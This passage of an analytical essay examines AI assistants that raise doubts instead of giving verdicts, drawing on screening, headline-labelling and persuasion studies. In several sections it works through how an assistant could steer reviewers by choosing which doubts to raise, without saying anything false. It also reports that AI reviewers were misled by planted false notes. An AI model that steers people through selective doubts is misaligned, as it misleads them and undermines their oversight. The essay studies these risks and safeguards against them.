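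The calculation assumes that the readers alone would have caught 71% of the flaws that the assistant flags, as well as 71% of those it misses. That is generous to the assistant. In the ImageChecker trial, the device tended to mark the cancers that readers would have found anyway and to fail on the ones they would have missed. A flag adds little if the reader was going to see the flaw regardless. More generally:

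break-even recall = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

Here the loss is how far the readers' catch rate falls on unflagged flaws, and the gain is how far it rises on flagged ones. If the loss stays at 32 points and readers still catch 90% of flagged flaws, the break-even recall climbs quickly as those flaws get easier:

| Share of the flagged flaws that readers would catch unaided | Gain from the flags | Recall needed to break even |
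|---|---|---|
| 71% | 19 points | 63% |
| 80% | 10 points | 76% |
| 85% | 5 points | 86% |
| 90% | none | 100% |

An assistant that finds only obvious flaws may therefore do harm even if it finds most of them. Alberdi and colleagues conclude that designers should tune such tools to catch what people miss, even if this doesn't improve the tools' own average accuracy.

Even above the break-even point, the assistant leaves some people worse off. In the original illustration, an assistant with 90% recall raises the number of flaws caught from 71 to about 85. But it leaves 10 flaws unflagged, and readers now catch about 4 of those instead of 7. In breast screening, the other three would be women whose cancers an unaided reader would have found. They may also have something in common, such as a type of tumour that the software can't recognise, in which case every woman with that type of tumour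 is worse off. These cases contradict the safety argument, which was that using the assistant would never be worse than having no assistant, even though readers catch more flaws on average.

### The implied truth effect

Experiments on news headlines isolate the effect of silence better than mammogram studies, where radiologists respond to the marks, the scores and the image at once. Researchers can show two groups the same unmarked headline and put warnings on other headlines for only one group.

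*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on this question. In the first, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a label on six of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The unwanted effect on unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the intended effect on labelled ones.

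The second experiment used a more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and 1,568 social media users said which stories they would consider sharing. The stamp cut the proportion of people who would share a false headline from 29.8% to 16.1%, but that proportion rose to 36.2% for false headlines left unstamped when others were stamped.

Participants had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones carried a stamp. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that anyone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule will trust unlabelled headlines more, whatever they believed beforehand and however often they think the fact-checkers err.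 The participants' reasoning was sound on average, but it misled them about the four false headlines that the checkers hadn't reached.

The warnings still did more good than harm in this experiment. Across all 16 false headlines, the average willingness to share fell from 29.8% to about 21%. Sharing fell by 13.7 points for false headlines with a stamp and rose by 6.4 points for those without one, so by the break-even formula, stamps would have to cover at least 32% of false headlines to reduce sharing overall. This assumes that both effects stay the same size, although people who know that few headlines have been checked should read less into a missing stamp.

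Later studies of labels on AI-generated images mostly found a similar but smaller effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Germans 12 Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI-generated or altered images. When three of those six were labelled, people trusted the unlabelled images slightly more. This increase was about a fifth as large as the drop in trust caused by a label. It was clear only for real photographs, where extra trust does no harm, but the study was too small to show whether the effect differed for AI images.

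*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this. The effect is probably real but small, at least among people scrolling through posts. They weren't searching for anything, whereas a radiologist is, and one who relaxes can miss something they would otherwise have found.

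### Designs that reduce reassurance

Pennycook and colleagues found one remedy that worked. For a third group, they also stamped "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. That left four true and four false headlines unstamped, so a missing stamp no longer indicated whether a headline was true. The extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared, and even reversed slightly. An assistant that can only raise doubts can't use this remedy, because a "TRUE" stamp is a clearance, like the green light that AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians, shows when it has no concerns. The closest substitute it can use is a list of what it did not examine. That list gives the reviewer a reason to look harder at those parts, but it makes everything else look safer.

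Useful flags always make silence informative, so the remaining remedies are meant to control when people learn that the assistant raised no flag and what they can do about it.

The simplest protection is to have people decide before they see any doubts. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection available against anchoring on the AI's answer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* summarises laboratory studies in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image rather than after a first decision. But asking people to decide first isn't enough. Alberdi's readers were told to examine the films in the normal way first, but they had the marked printouts to hand, so nothing enforced the order.

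Software can make readers search first by hiding the assistant's marks until they have recorded every spot they find suspicious. It could also stop readers from withdrawing a suspicion once the marks appear. The assistant could then never cause a reader to withdraw a correct finding, though readers might still search less carefully because they knew that help was coming.

The rule also has drawbacks. In Alberdi's experiment, readers with the device correctly judged 94% of the healthy women whose films had no marks, compared with 88% for readers without it. If silence helped readers leave healthy women alone, a rule that made them ignore it would send some of those women for unnecessary tests. Alberdi and colleagues also warn that busy readers may find such procedures cumbersome and look for ways around them. They suggest planting occasional test cases with wrong output among the real ones,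 to remind readers that the device can fail.

Another approach hides each mark until the reader asks about that location. Rianne Hupse and colleagues in the Netherlands tested this with nine radiologists and three trainees, who read 200 cases, including 80 cancers, with the marks visible and with them hidden. AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* that average sensitivity was 84% with visible marks and 91% when readers had to click on a spot to see whether the computer had marked it. Readers checked only a few places, so they saw fewer false marks.

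Hupse's design gives up the original purpose of the marks, which was to point out tumours the reader had overlooked, and instead helps the reader judge the ones they have already noticed. It also makes silence more specific. A film with no marks might mean many things, but a reader who clicks on a worrying patch and sees no mark has in effect been told that the patch isn't suspicious. Clicking also revealed a suspicion score. The design may be a better way to use a computer's judgement, but it isn't one-directional assistance.

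An assistant can also check a reader's decisions after they are made. It examines only the items the reader passed, and somebody looks again at any it flags. If it doesn't flag an item, nobody hears anything, and the silence can't influence the reader's judgement because it has already been submitted.

With the numbers from the break-even illustration, readers would first catch 71 of 100 flaws on their own. An assistant that flagged 63% of the other 29 would point to about 18, and if a second look confirmed 90% of those, the total would rise to about 87. When readers saw the flags while still deciding, the same 63% rate merely broke even. Since people and software often miss the same things, a rate of 30% on those 29 flaws may be more realistic, which would still bring the total to about 79.

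Whatever the order of work, people may relax because they know a check will follow. In the 30% case, the benefit disappears if the reader's own catch rate falls from 71% to about 60%. None of the breast-screening experiments described here tested this kind of extra reader, so we don't know how far the catch rate would fall.

The assistant could instead avoid silence by asking a fixed number of questions about every item. If each of the 1,000 code changes came with three questions, no change would stand out for having none. This follows from the logic of the headline experiments, but they didn't test it. The questions would still differ in content. A reviewer who gets "Could two customers with the same name share this discount?" on one change and "Have you considered edge cases?" on the next will soon work out that vague questions mean the assistant found nothing. To prevent this, the assistant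 would have to ask equally pointed questions about sound changes, and the reviewer would then have to answer 3,000 questions to find 10 flaws.

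## Can an assistant mislead by choosing which doubts to raise?

Asking the same number of questions about everything would also make it harder for an assistant to favour one option. An assistant can favour an option without saying anything false. Suppose a research funder can afford one of two equally good proposals, each with six real weaknesses, and would find three in each by reading alone. The assistant asks three questions about the first proposal, which point to the three weaknesses the funder missed, and none about the second. The funder now knows of six weaknesses in the first proposal and three in the second, and will probably fund the second.

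Selective questioning would mislead the funder even if the second proposal were worse. If the second had eight weaknesses and the funder found only four, the first would still look worse with its six known weaknesses. All three of the assistant's questions are fair, the funder can confirm them in minutes, and the funder reads both proposals as closely as before. The four premises of the safety argument can therefore all hold while the funder makes a worse choice than they would have made alone. The argument works when people judge items one at a time, but when they compare options, learning more about only one can make the comparison less accurate.

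### Steering a reviewer who knows the policy

A careful funder would notice that the assistant had questioned only one proposal and would allow for it, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that such care doesn't prevent steering. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty, and must report the results honestly. The judge knows the investigation's design and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wins the most convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones.

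The same numbers work for code review. Suppose 30 of 100 changes are flawed, and someone has built an assistant to get as many changes rejected as possible:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 30 | 0 |
| Sound changes | 30 | 40 |

A flagged change has a 50% chance of being flawed, so a reviewer who rejects at 50% rejects all 60 flagged changes. If the assistant flagged only the flawed changes, the reviewer would reject 30. With no assistant, the reviewer would accept everything, since each change would have a 30% chance of being flawed, which is below the threshold.

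The reviewer is no worse off on average. Accepting every change is the right decision for the 70 sound ones. Following the flags also gives 70 right decisions, because the reviewer rejects the 30 flawed changes and accepts 40 sound ones. This agrees with Good's theorem, but the reviewer gains nothing from the assistant, even though it can evidently tell flawed changes from sound ones and could have helped the reviewer decide all 100 correctly. The programmers whose 30 sound changes the reviewer rejected are clearly worse off.

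The method works because a rational reviewer's beliefs have to average out to the base rate. Here the reviewer ends up 50% suspicious of 60 changes and 0% suspicious of 40, which averages 30%. The assistant removes all suspicion from changes the reviewer would have accepted anyway, and this lets it bring more of the others up to the threshold. If the base rate is below the threshold:

largest share rejected = base rate ÷ rejection threshold

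A reviewer who rejects only at 75% would therefore reject at most 40 of the 100 changes. The formula also implies that reviewers are easier to steer when flaws are more dangerous, because reviewers then reject at a lower risk. In the earlier example with 10 flawed changes in 1,000, merging a flawed change lost 50 points and merging a sound one gained 1, so rejection made sense once the risk reached 1 in 51. If an assistant flagged the 10 flawed changes along with 500 sound ones, the reviewer would have no reason not to reject all 510. The average score would then be 0.49 points, the same as if the reviewer had merged everything.

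This protection disappears if the reviewer is wrong about the flagging policy, as in the earlier case of the reviewer who trusted a false recall figure. Formal models of persuasion usually assume that the person being persuaded understands the speaker's strategy (Little, 2023), but users of an AI assistant rarely do. If the assistant flagged 34 of the 70 sound changes and no flawed ones, a reviewer who trusted its flags would make 36 correct decisions, compared with 70 unaided.

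### Manufactured doubt

Companies used selective doubt long before AI. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes cancer. The companies paid for research into other possible causes and publicised the questions that remained open. A few of the scientists who helped them later raised doubts about global warming.

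Many of these questions were reasonable on their own, since no body of research answers everything. They misled the public because the industry questioned the safety of cigarettes much less, and because the default was to keep selling cigarettes while doubts remained. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to a lobby group that chooses which studies to fund but can't hide the results. A group that can hide results has even more room to mislead.

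An assistant can favour the status quo without anyone intending it. If it questions every proposed change to a hospital's procedures but never asks what happens if the hospital keeps the old ones, all its doubts count against change.

### Which doubts people pursue

People rarely have time to follow up every doubt, so they choose which ones to pursue based on their existing beliefs. A reviewer who thinks one proposal has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw and another has a 5% chance will sensibly spend a spare hour checking the first. The second then keeps its good reputation partly because nobody has checked it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, makes this worse.

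*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written questions help people check an AI's answers. A 2026 conference paper by the same group reports the same experiments, so it isn't separate evidence. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

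Participants who received the questions did no better than the others, getting 73% right compared with 74%, a difference that could be chance. Experts later examined the questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong. Every set contained at least one question that could lead a non-expert towards the truth, but on average only 39% of the six questions in a set could. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Someone with 20 minutes and no legal training had little chance of picking out the useful questions.

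In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. Someone who looks into a doubt and finds nothing can therefore be reassured much as if the assistant had raised no doubt, although they may have asked the wrong question or stopped too early.

The questions may even have done some harm. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but the group with the questions moved less when it was right, so they had become more sceptical only of the correct answers. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the questions came from one fairly old model, so better questions might well do better.

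Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

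### False doubts about sound work

A more direct danger is that someone believes a false doubt and rejects correct work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans that the AI marked wrongly, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the premise that false doubts are harmless only to people who can check them.

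How hard a doubt is to refute also matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on coarse, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

A persuasive explanation can make a false doubt more damaging. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia before and after feedback from an AI. When the AI called a true headline false, people's belief in it fell more if the AI also gave a deceptive explanation. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion. The model was GPT-3, which wrote far less fluently than current models.

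But people don't accept every accusation. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people personal stories and an AI's verdict on whether each was a lie. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when the AI called the story a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people expect honesty by default and that accusing someone of lying carries a social penalty. Ordering another scan carries no such penalty, which may be one reason the inexperienced readers gave in more easily.

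AI reviewers have the same weakness, which matters where one model raises doubts and another acts on them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models the tools to test whether another AI had completed a task, then added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the work. With the note, a model got wrong up to 40% of the verdicts it had got right without it. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes falsely claiming that the AI had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes falsely claiming that it had succeeded.

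The models had often done the checking properly. In one case, the reviewing model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work anyway because the expert had failed it. For the two Claude models in the study, between two thirds and three quarters of the harmful reversals followed this pattern. Checking a doubt therefore protects a reviewer only if the reviewer trusts the result of the check over the source of the doubt.

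In a further test on one of the models, notes that asserted an error influenced the model much more than notes that asked it to check for one. This is a reason to prefer assistants that ask questions, at least when the reviewer is an AI.

### Deliberate selection and blind spots

Uneven doubts may simply reflect how a team words its requests, so they don't prove that anyone is steering. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared AI reviewers' verdicts when they only had to judge a program and when they also had to explain and fix it. The longer request raised the rejection rate for programs labeled correct by 5.4 percentage points. Many of the rejected programs turned out to be defective, and with corrected labels the increase was smaller, from 3.7% to 5.9%. A company that used the short request for one team and the long one for another would treat their code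 differently without meaning to.

How the work is presented can have a larger effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. They varied how thoroughly each recommendation described the checks behind it, but kept the recommendation and the evidence the same. More detailed descriptions raised wrongful rejections from 58% to 96% in the most affected model, but barely changed the results for the two Claude models. So conscientious authors could attract more doubts than careless ones just by describing their checks in more detail.

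A third cause is a blind spot that the critic shares with the model whose work it checks. If both learned from similar data, both may accept the same false claim, so the critic won't question it. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of AI evaluators, warns that models built from the same base may share blind spots, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Related evidence suggests that AI reviewers go easier on AI work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI assessed individual comments from reviews of scientific papers, and experts checked its assessments. The AI wrongly called 41 sound comments incorrect, 29 from people and 12 from AI reviewers. It accepted 13 incorrect comments, 10 of them from AI reviewers. In one case it dismissed a person's vaguely worded concern about limited data, which both experts considered correct. The raw counts don't show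 why, since an AI may prefer precise wording rather than AI authorship. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a much smaller trial in which an AI found no faults in its own critique of a paper but flagged several in critiques by people.

To help tell favouritism from other causes, someone can swap the names on two proposals, leave the text unchanged and run the assistant again. If the doubts move with the names, the assistant is favouring someone. If they stay with the text, it may have a blind spot, or it may have found a real difference between the proposals. Asking the same assistant many times, as Roger proposes, can expose a doubt that it usually leaves out. If it can't produce the doubt at all, a different model might still raise it.

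### Safeguards against uneven doubt

An assistant is less likely to mislead through its choice of doubts if it has the same instructions and search time for every option, including changing nothing, and reports every doubt that meets the same standard. An option with more doubts is then probably weaker, although blind spots can still distort the comparison. Raising an equal number of doubts about each option is a poor measure of equal scrutiny, because three questions about formatting don't balance three about missing evidence. Also, if one proposal has 20 faults and another has 3, showing three of each hides the difference.

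Showing both sides has helped in some cases. In the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments did better on questions where the chatbot's own answer was wrong. Across all questions they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not clear evidence of an overall benefit.

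*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested evaluative AI, a design that presents evidence for and against the options, with people reporting illegal online content. The design reduced the harm from AI answers that were nearly right, but there was no evidence that it stopped over-broad answers from leading people to report more than they should.

Adding critics catches more flaws only if the critics miss different ones. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. If all three have a blind spot for the same 8% of flaws, they still miss about 8% together, and adding more critics of the same kind won't help. Adding critics also increases false alarms. Three independent critics that each flag 5% of sound items will together flag about 14% of them.

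Experiments with AI judges suggest using different models as critics and being careful about letting them confer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on panels of models that discussed which of two claims was true. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of varied models from 58% to 64%, but did not help panels of copies of one model. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Critics that submit their doubts separately at least can't talk one another out of a correct doubt. Human reviewers also lose independence if they all start from the same AI critique.

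A right of rebuttal lets someone answer a doubt before it influences the decision. Carro and colleagues also tested people, who chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of a model. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Other people questioned a single model that argued for one claim, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The groups started from different levels, and 58% is not far above guessing, but hearing both sides seems to help more than one-sided advice. The drawback, as with any debate, is that the AI would then answer doubts as well as raise them.

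Authors can also reply for themselves, and software could highlight the doubts that most need a reply. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks for false premises in reviewers' criticisms. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper never summarised its takeaways, and the authors answered that every experiment section ended with a summary. In the reviews used to test the system, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that the system ranked as most suspicious, so roughly nine in ten of those flags would still be wrong.

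Rebuttal works best against false doubts. The funder's three questions about the first proposal were all valid, so the applicants who wrote it could only concede the points. To restore the balance, they would have to question the second proposal themselves, which few applicants have the chance to do.

Brown and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing model to ignore earlier verdicts. With this instruction, the false note led the model to overturn 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the note also led it to fix only 12% of its mistaken verdicts, down from 30%, so telling a model to distrust doubts in general makes it miss useful ones too.

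A log of what the assistant questioned would let an auditor look for patterns that no single reviewer can see. It should record the items the assistant examined and the doubts it raised or discarded. If an assistant questioned 10% of one team's changes and 5% of another's, an auditor would need about 430 changes from each team for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would then have to find out whether the first team's code was really worse. A single decision, such as the choice between two proposals, offers no pattern to find, so the auditor would have to run the assistant again with the names swapped.

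## Do people decide better when given questions, alternatives or objections?

An assistant that questions every option equally is still worth having only if people decide better with it. The safety argument shows, at best, that they won't decide worse. Researchers can test for a benefit in controlled experiments by setting tasks with known answers and giving different people different kinds of help.

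### Questions

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some read an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the statement, and some got the same kind of information as a question. People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups, even though the AI's explanations were always correct.

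One of the statements, described in Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, used the case of a player who had stabbed another after losing a game as evidence that violent video games cause aggression. The question was whether one aggressive player meant that everyone who plays such games will become aggressive. That comes close to stating the flaw, and a reader can answer it without outside knowledge. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, the questions also made people more eager to check information against other sources.

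A later experiment, *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from questions. In it, 98 people judged 40 claims as true or false. They gave a first answer to each claim and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The advice came in eight styles, including a plain statement of the most important evidence and a Socratic question, which probes what a person has assumed or overlooked.

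Across all the styles, accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it. Socratic questions produced no detectable gain in accuracy, although confidence rose with them as it did with every other style. People also took 18 seconds longer over each claim when they got questions than when they got the evidence directly.

One claim was that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS. He actually co-founded Nike, and the Socratic question asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. Suppose 40 out of 100 people believe the claim, and 5 of those 40 know that Knight co-founded Nike but haven't thought of it. The question may lead those 5 to correct themselves. Stating plainly that Knight co-founded Nike would give all 40 the fact they need.

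Another style suggested rival interpretations. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, participants read questions about whether Narrows, his actual birthplace, was part of Atlanta, a separate town, or even in the country of Georgia. Any gain from this style could not be distinguished from chance, and participants ranked it among their least favourite. One found the questions so frustrating that they ended up reading only the factual statement that came first.

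The experiment has two important limits. Each style appeared with only five claims, and no claim appeared with more than one style, so the Socratic questions may have come with five claims on which people's minds were hard to change. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand, and a good model might produce better questions. They call the study exploratory.

The two results are consistent if a question helps only when it gives people what they were missing, or when they can easily work out what's missing themselves. In the logic experiment, the flaw was in the statement itself and the question pointed to it. In the fact-checking experiment, people needed a fact that many didn't have. Recchia's participants could search online for missing facts, but most of the questions they received were unlikely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Neither Danry's experiment nor Sabouri's tested this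 explanation directly, which would require asking both vague and pointed questions about the same statements.

Questions may also come too late if an AI has already given its answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 decisions about meals for someone with diabetes. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's suggestion, and then got one of six kinds of extra support. Eighteen of them got AI-written questions about the suggestion, which did not significantly improve their accuracy. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

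In cases where the AI was wrong, participants made 203 correct decisions before seeing its suggestion, then abandoned 94 of them (46%) after seeing it. The questions came later, so they had to undo these changes. An assistant that only asks questions would not have given the wrong suggestion, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well questions work on their own.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents Danry's design to product teams as a way to encourage critical thinking. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells teams to test such measures with their own users.

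### Objections and rival options in groups

In a group, a doubt can help even if the assistant knows nothing about the right answer, because it may prompt someone else to share what they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* tested this with 138 groups of three people, who used an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate was rated on ten attributes, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone could see four of each candidate's ratings, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew.

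In two thirds of the groups, the language model GPT-5 followed the conversation. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by arguing for another candidate when the group seemed to be settling on one. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (56.5%). Groups did equally well whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the odds of success with the model could plausibly be 1.3 to 5.6 times the odds without it.

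The experiment can't show how much the objections contributed, because the researchers tested all three kinds of message together. Nearly every participant saw a summary, and most saw an objection. Summaries may have helped a great deal in a task with 30 ratings to track. The groups also had to vote unanimously to succeed, and those with the model were much more likely to do so. Some of the gain may come from winning over a third member when two had already found the right candidate.

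Objections could still have helped. If the model argues for candidate B, a member who privately knows something good about B has a reason to mention it. Groups that shared one model revealed 2.3 privately held facts about the right candidate on average, compared with 1.7 in groups without a model. Groups whose members each had a private model revealed 1.9, not clearly more than groups without a model, yet they chose just as well as the groups that shared one.

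In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied objections without the summaries. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from a program that was right 66% of the time. The program was right only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few previous offences, whom the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data.

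A language model objected to the program's prediction in some groups and to the majority's view in others. It either asked critical questions only at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion. The version that challenged the program and kept replying significantly improved the groups' judgement about when to rely on the program. This benefit appeared mainly for defendants like those in the training data, and not for those for whom the program's predictions were no better than chance. Challenging the majority had no clear effect.

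It may matter whether an objection targets the AI program or the group's majority, because groups already tend to trust such programs too much. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups over-relied on AI even more than individuals did. An objection to the program therefore counters a known bias, while the majority view may be right or wrong.

The people who worked with the most successful version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether objections work. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 48 people in 12 groups discussed workplace decisions with and without a model that objected after about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the model took part, but the researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better.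 Participants did not feel clearly safer speaking up, although a main purpose of the design was to protect people who disagree with the majority.

Sabouri's participants also most preferred a style whose effect on their accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. It surrounded the relevant facts with tangential details.

Nemeth's concern about assigned dissent also applies here. Human devil's advocates often argue unconvincingly for views they don't hold, and they may worry about being rejected by the group. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would avoid both problems, and a model doesn't risk losing a place in the group. But if people know that it will object whatever they choose, they can't learn anything about their choice from the fact that it objects.

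Suppose a group's first choice is wrong 20% of the time. A sincere critic objects to 80% of the wrong choices and 20% of the right ones, so when this critic objects, the choice has a 50% chance of being wrong. If a model objects every time, the chance stays at 20%, and the group can learn only from the content of the objection. A model told to object can still point out a real problem, but the group has to judge the argument on its merits.

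Asking for more objections can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to believe an event was predictable after learning how it turned out. A common remedy is to think of ways the event could have gone differently. When the researchers asked people for many alternatives instead of a few, the bias grew stronger, apparently because people found it hard to think of so many and concluded that other outcomes had been unlikely.

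This suggests that an assistant should avoid asking a user for ten reasons why a plan might fail. The effect may not occur if the assistant supplies the ten reasons, because the user doesn't have to struggle to think of them. The experiment didn't test that case.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also show people what it has found and leave the conclusion to them. Such an assistant can settle doubts as well as raise them, because a quotation that supports a claim gives the reader a reason to stop checking. But researchers can still use it to test what happens when an AI withholds its verdict.

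Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested this by having people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini language model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Separate groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of its output, and another group worked unaided. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right for about 60% of them.

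| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Debate between two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

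The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw the full output were not significantly more accurate than people who worked unaided. A gain of about 15 points on 60% of the sentences adds 9 points overall, and a loss of about 22 points on the other 40% would cancel it.

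Like quotations, a verdict shown alone, without reasoning or a confidence score, helped people when the AI was right. The evidence that it hurt them when the AI was wrong was inconclusive. The case for quotations is still stronger, because people who saw them did slightly better even when the AI was wrong, and only quotations clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences.

The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the search results and the debates, since neither seemed to help or hurt. This is plausible because people could already search the web, so a list of results saved them little work, and they still had to find the relevant passage. In the debate, the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't, so readers still had to work out which case was better. The average effect could also be close to zero because some people benefited and others were misled.

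The quotations may have been harmless partly because most of them were sound. The assistant copied them word for word from web pages, and it could find a relevant passage even when its verdict was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how people would cope with quotations selected to mislead them.

Explanations may also draw attention away from evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict. They rated these documents the most useful information whether or not the AI gave an explanation, but used them less when it did. In pilot sessions, people with no time limit often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and asked participants to judge the AI's verdict instead of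 the claim.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) continued some of the same research effort, covering general knowledge, long texts, fact-checking and deception detection. One part of the study showed people the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The study didn't test quotations without a verdict, so it can't show whether the earlier result with them holds for other tasks.

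On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. When shown the two answers, they were right 38.3% of the time, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller rise could be chance.

The second answer is in principle a counterhypothesis, but people favoured the first even when the second was correct. The order worked like a ranking. Shuffling the answers would remove that signal, although one explanation might still sound more convincing.

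In another part of the study, the model broke each question into smaller ones, asked people for help with those it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not change on any of the three deception tests, where the model had split up the wrong problem. In one case, people were supposed to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model asked them about gardening because that was the topic of the conversation. Such questions don't help people decide, however clear they are, because they are unrelated to the decision.

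### What people keep when the help ends

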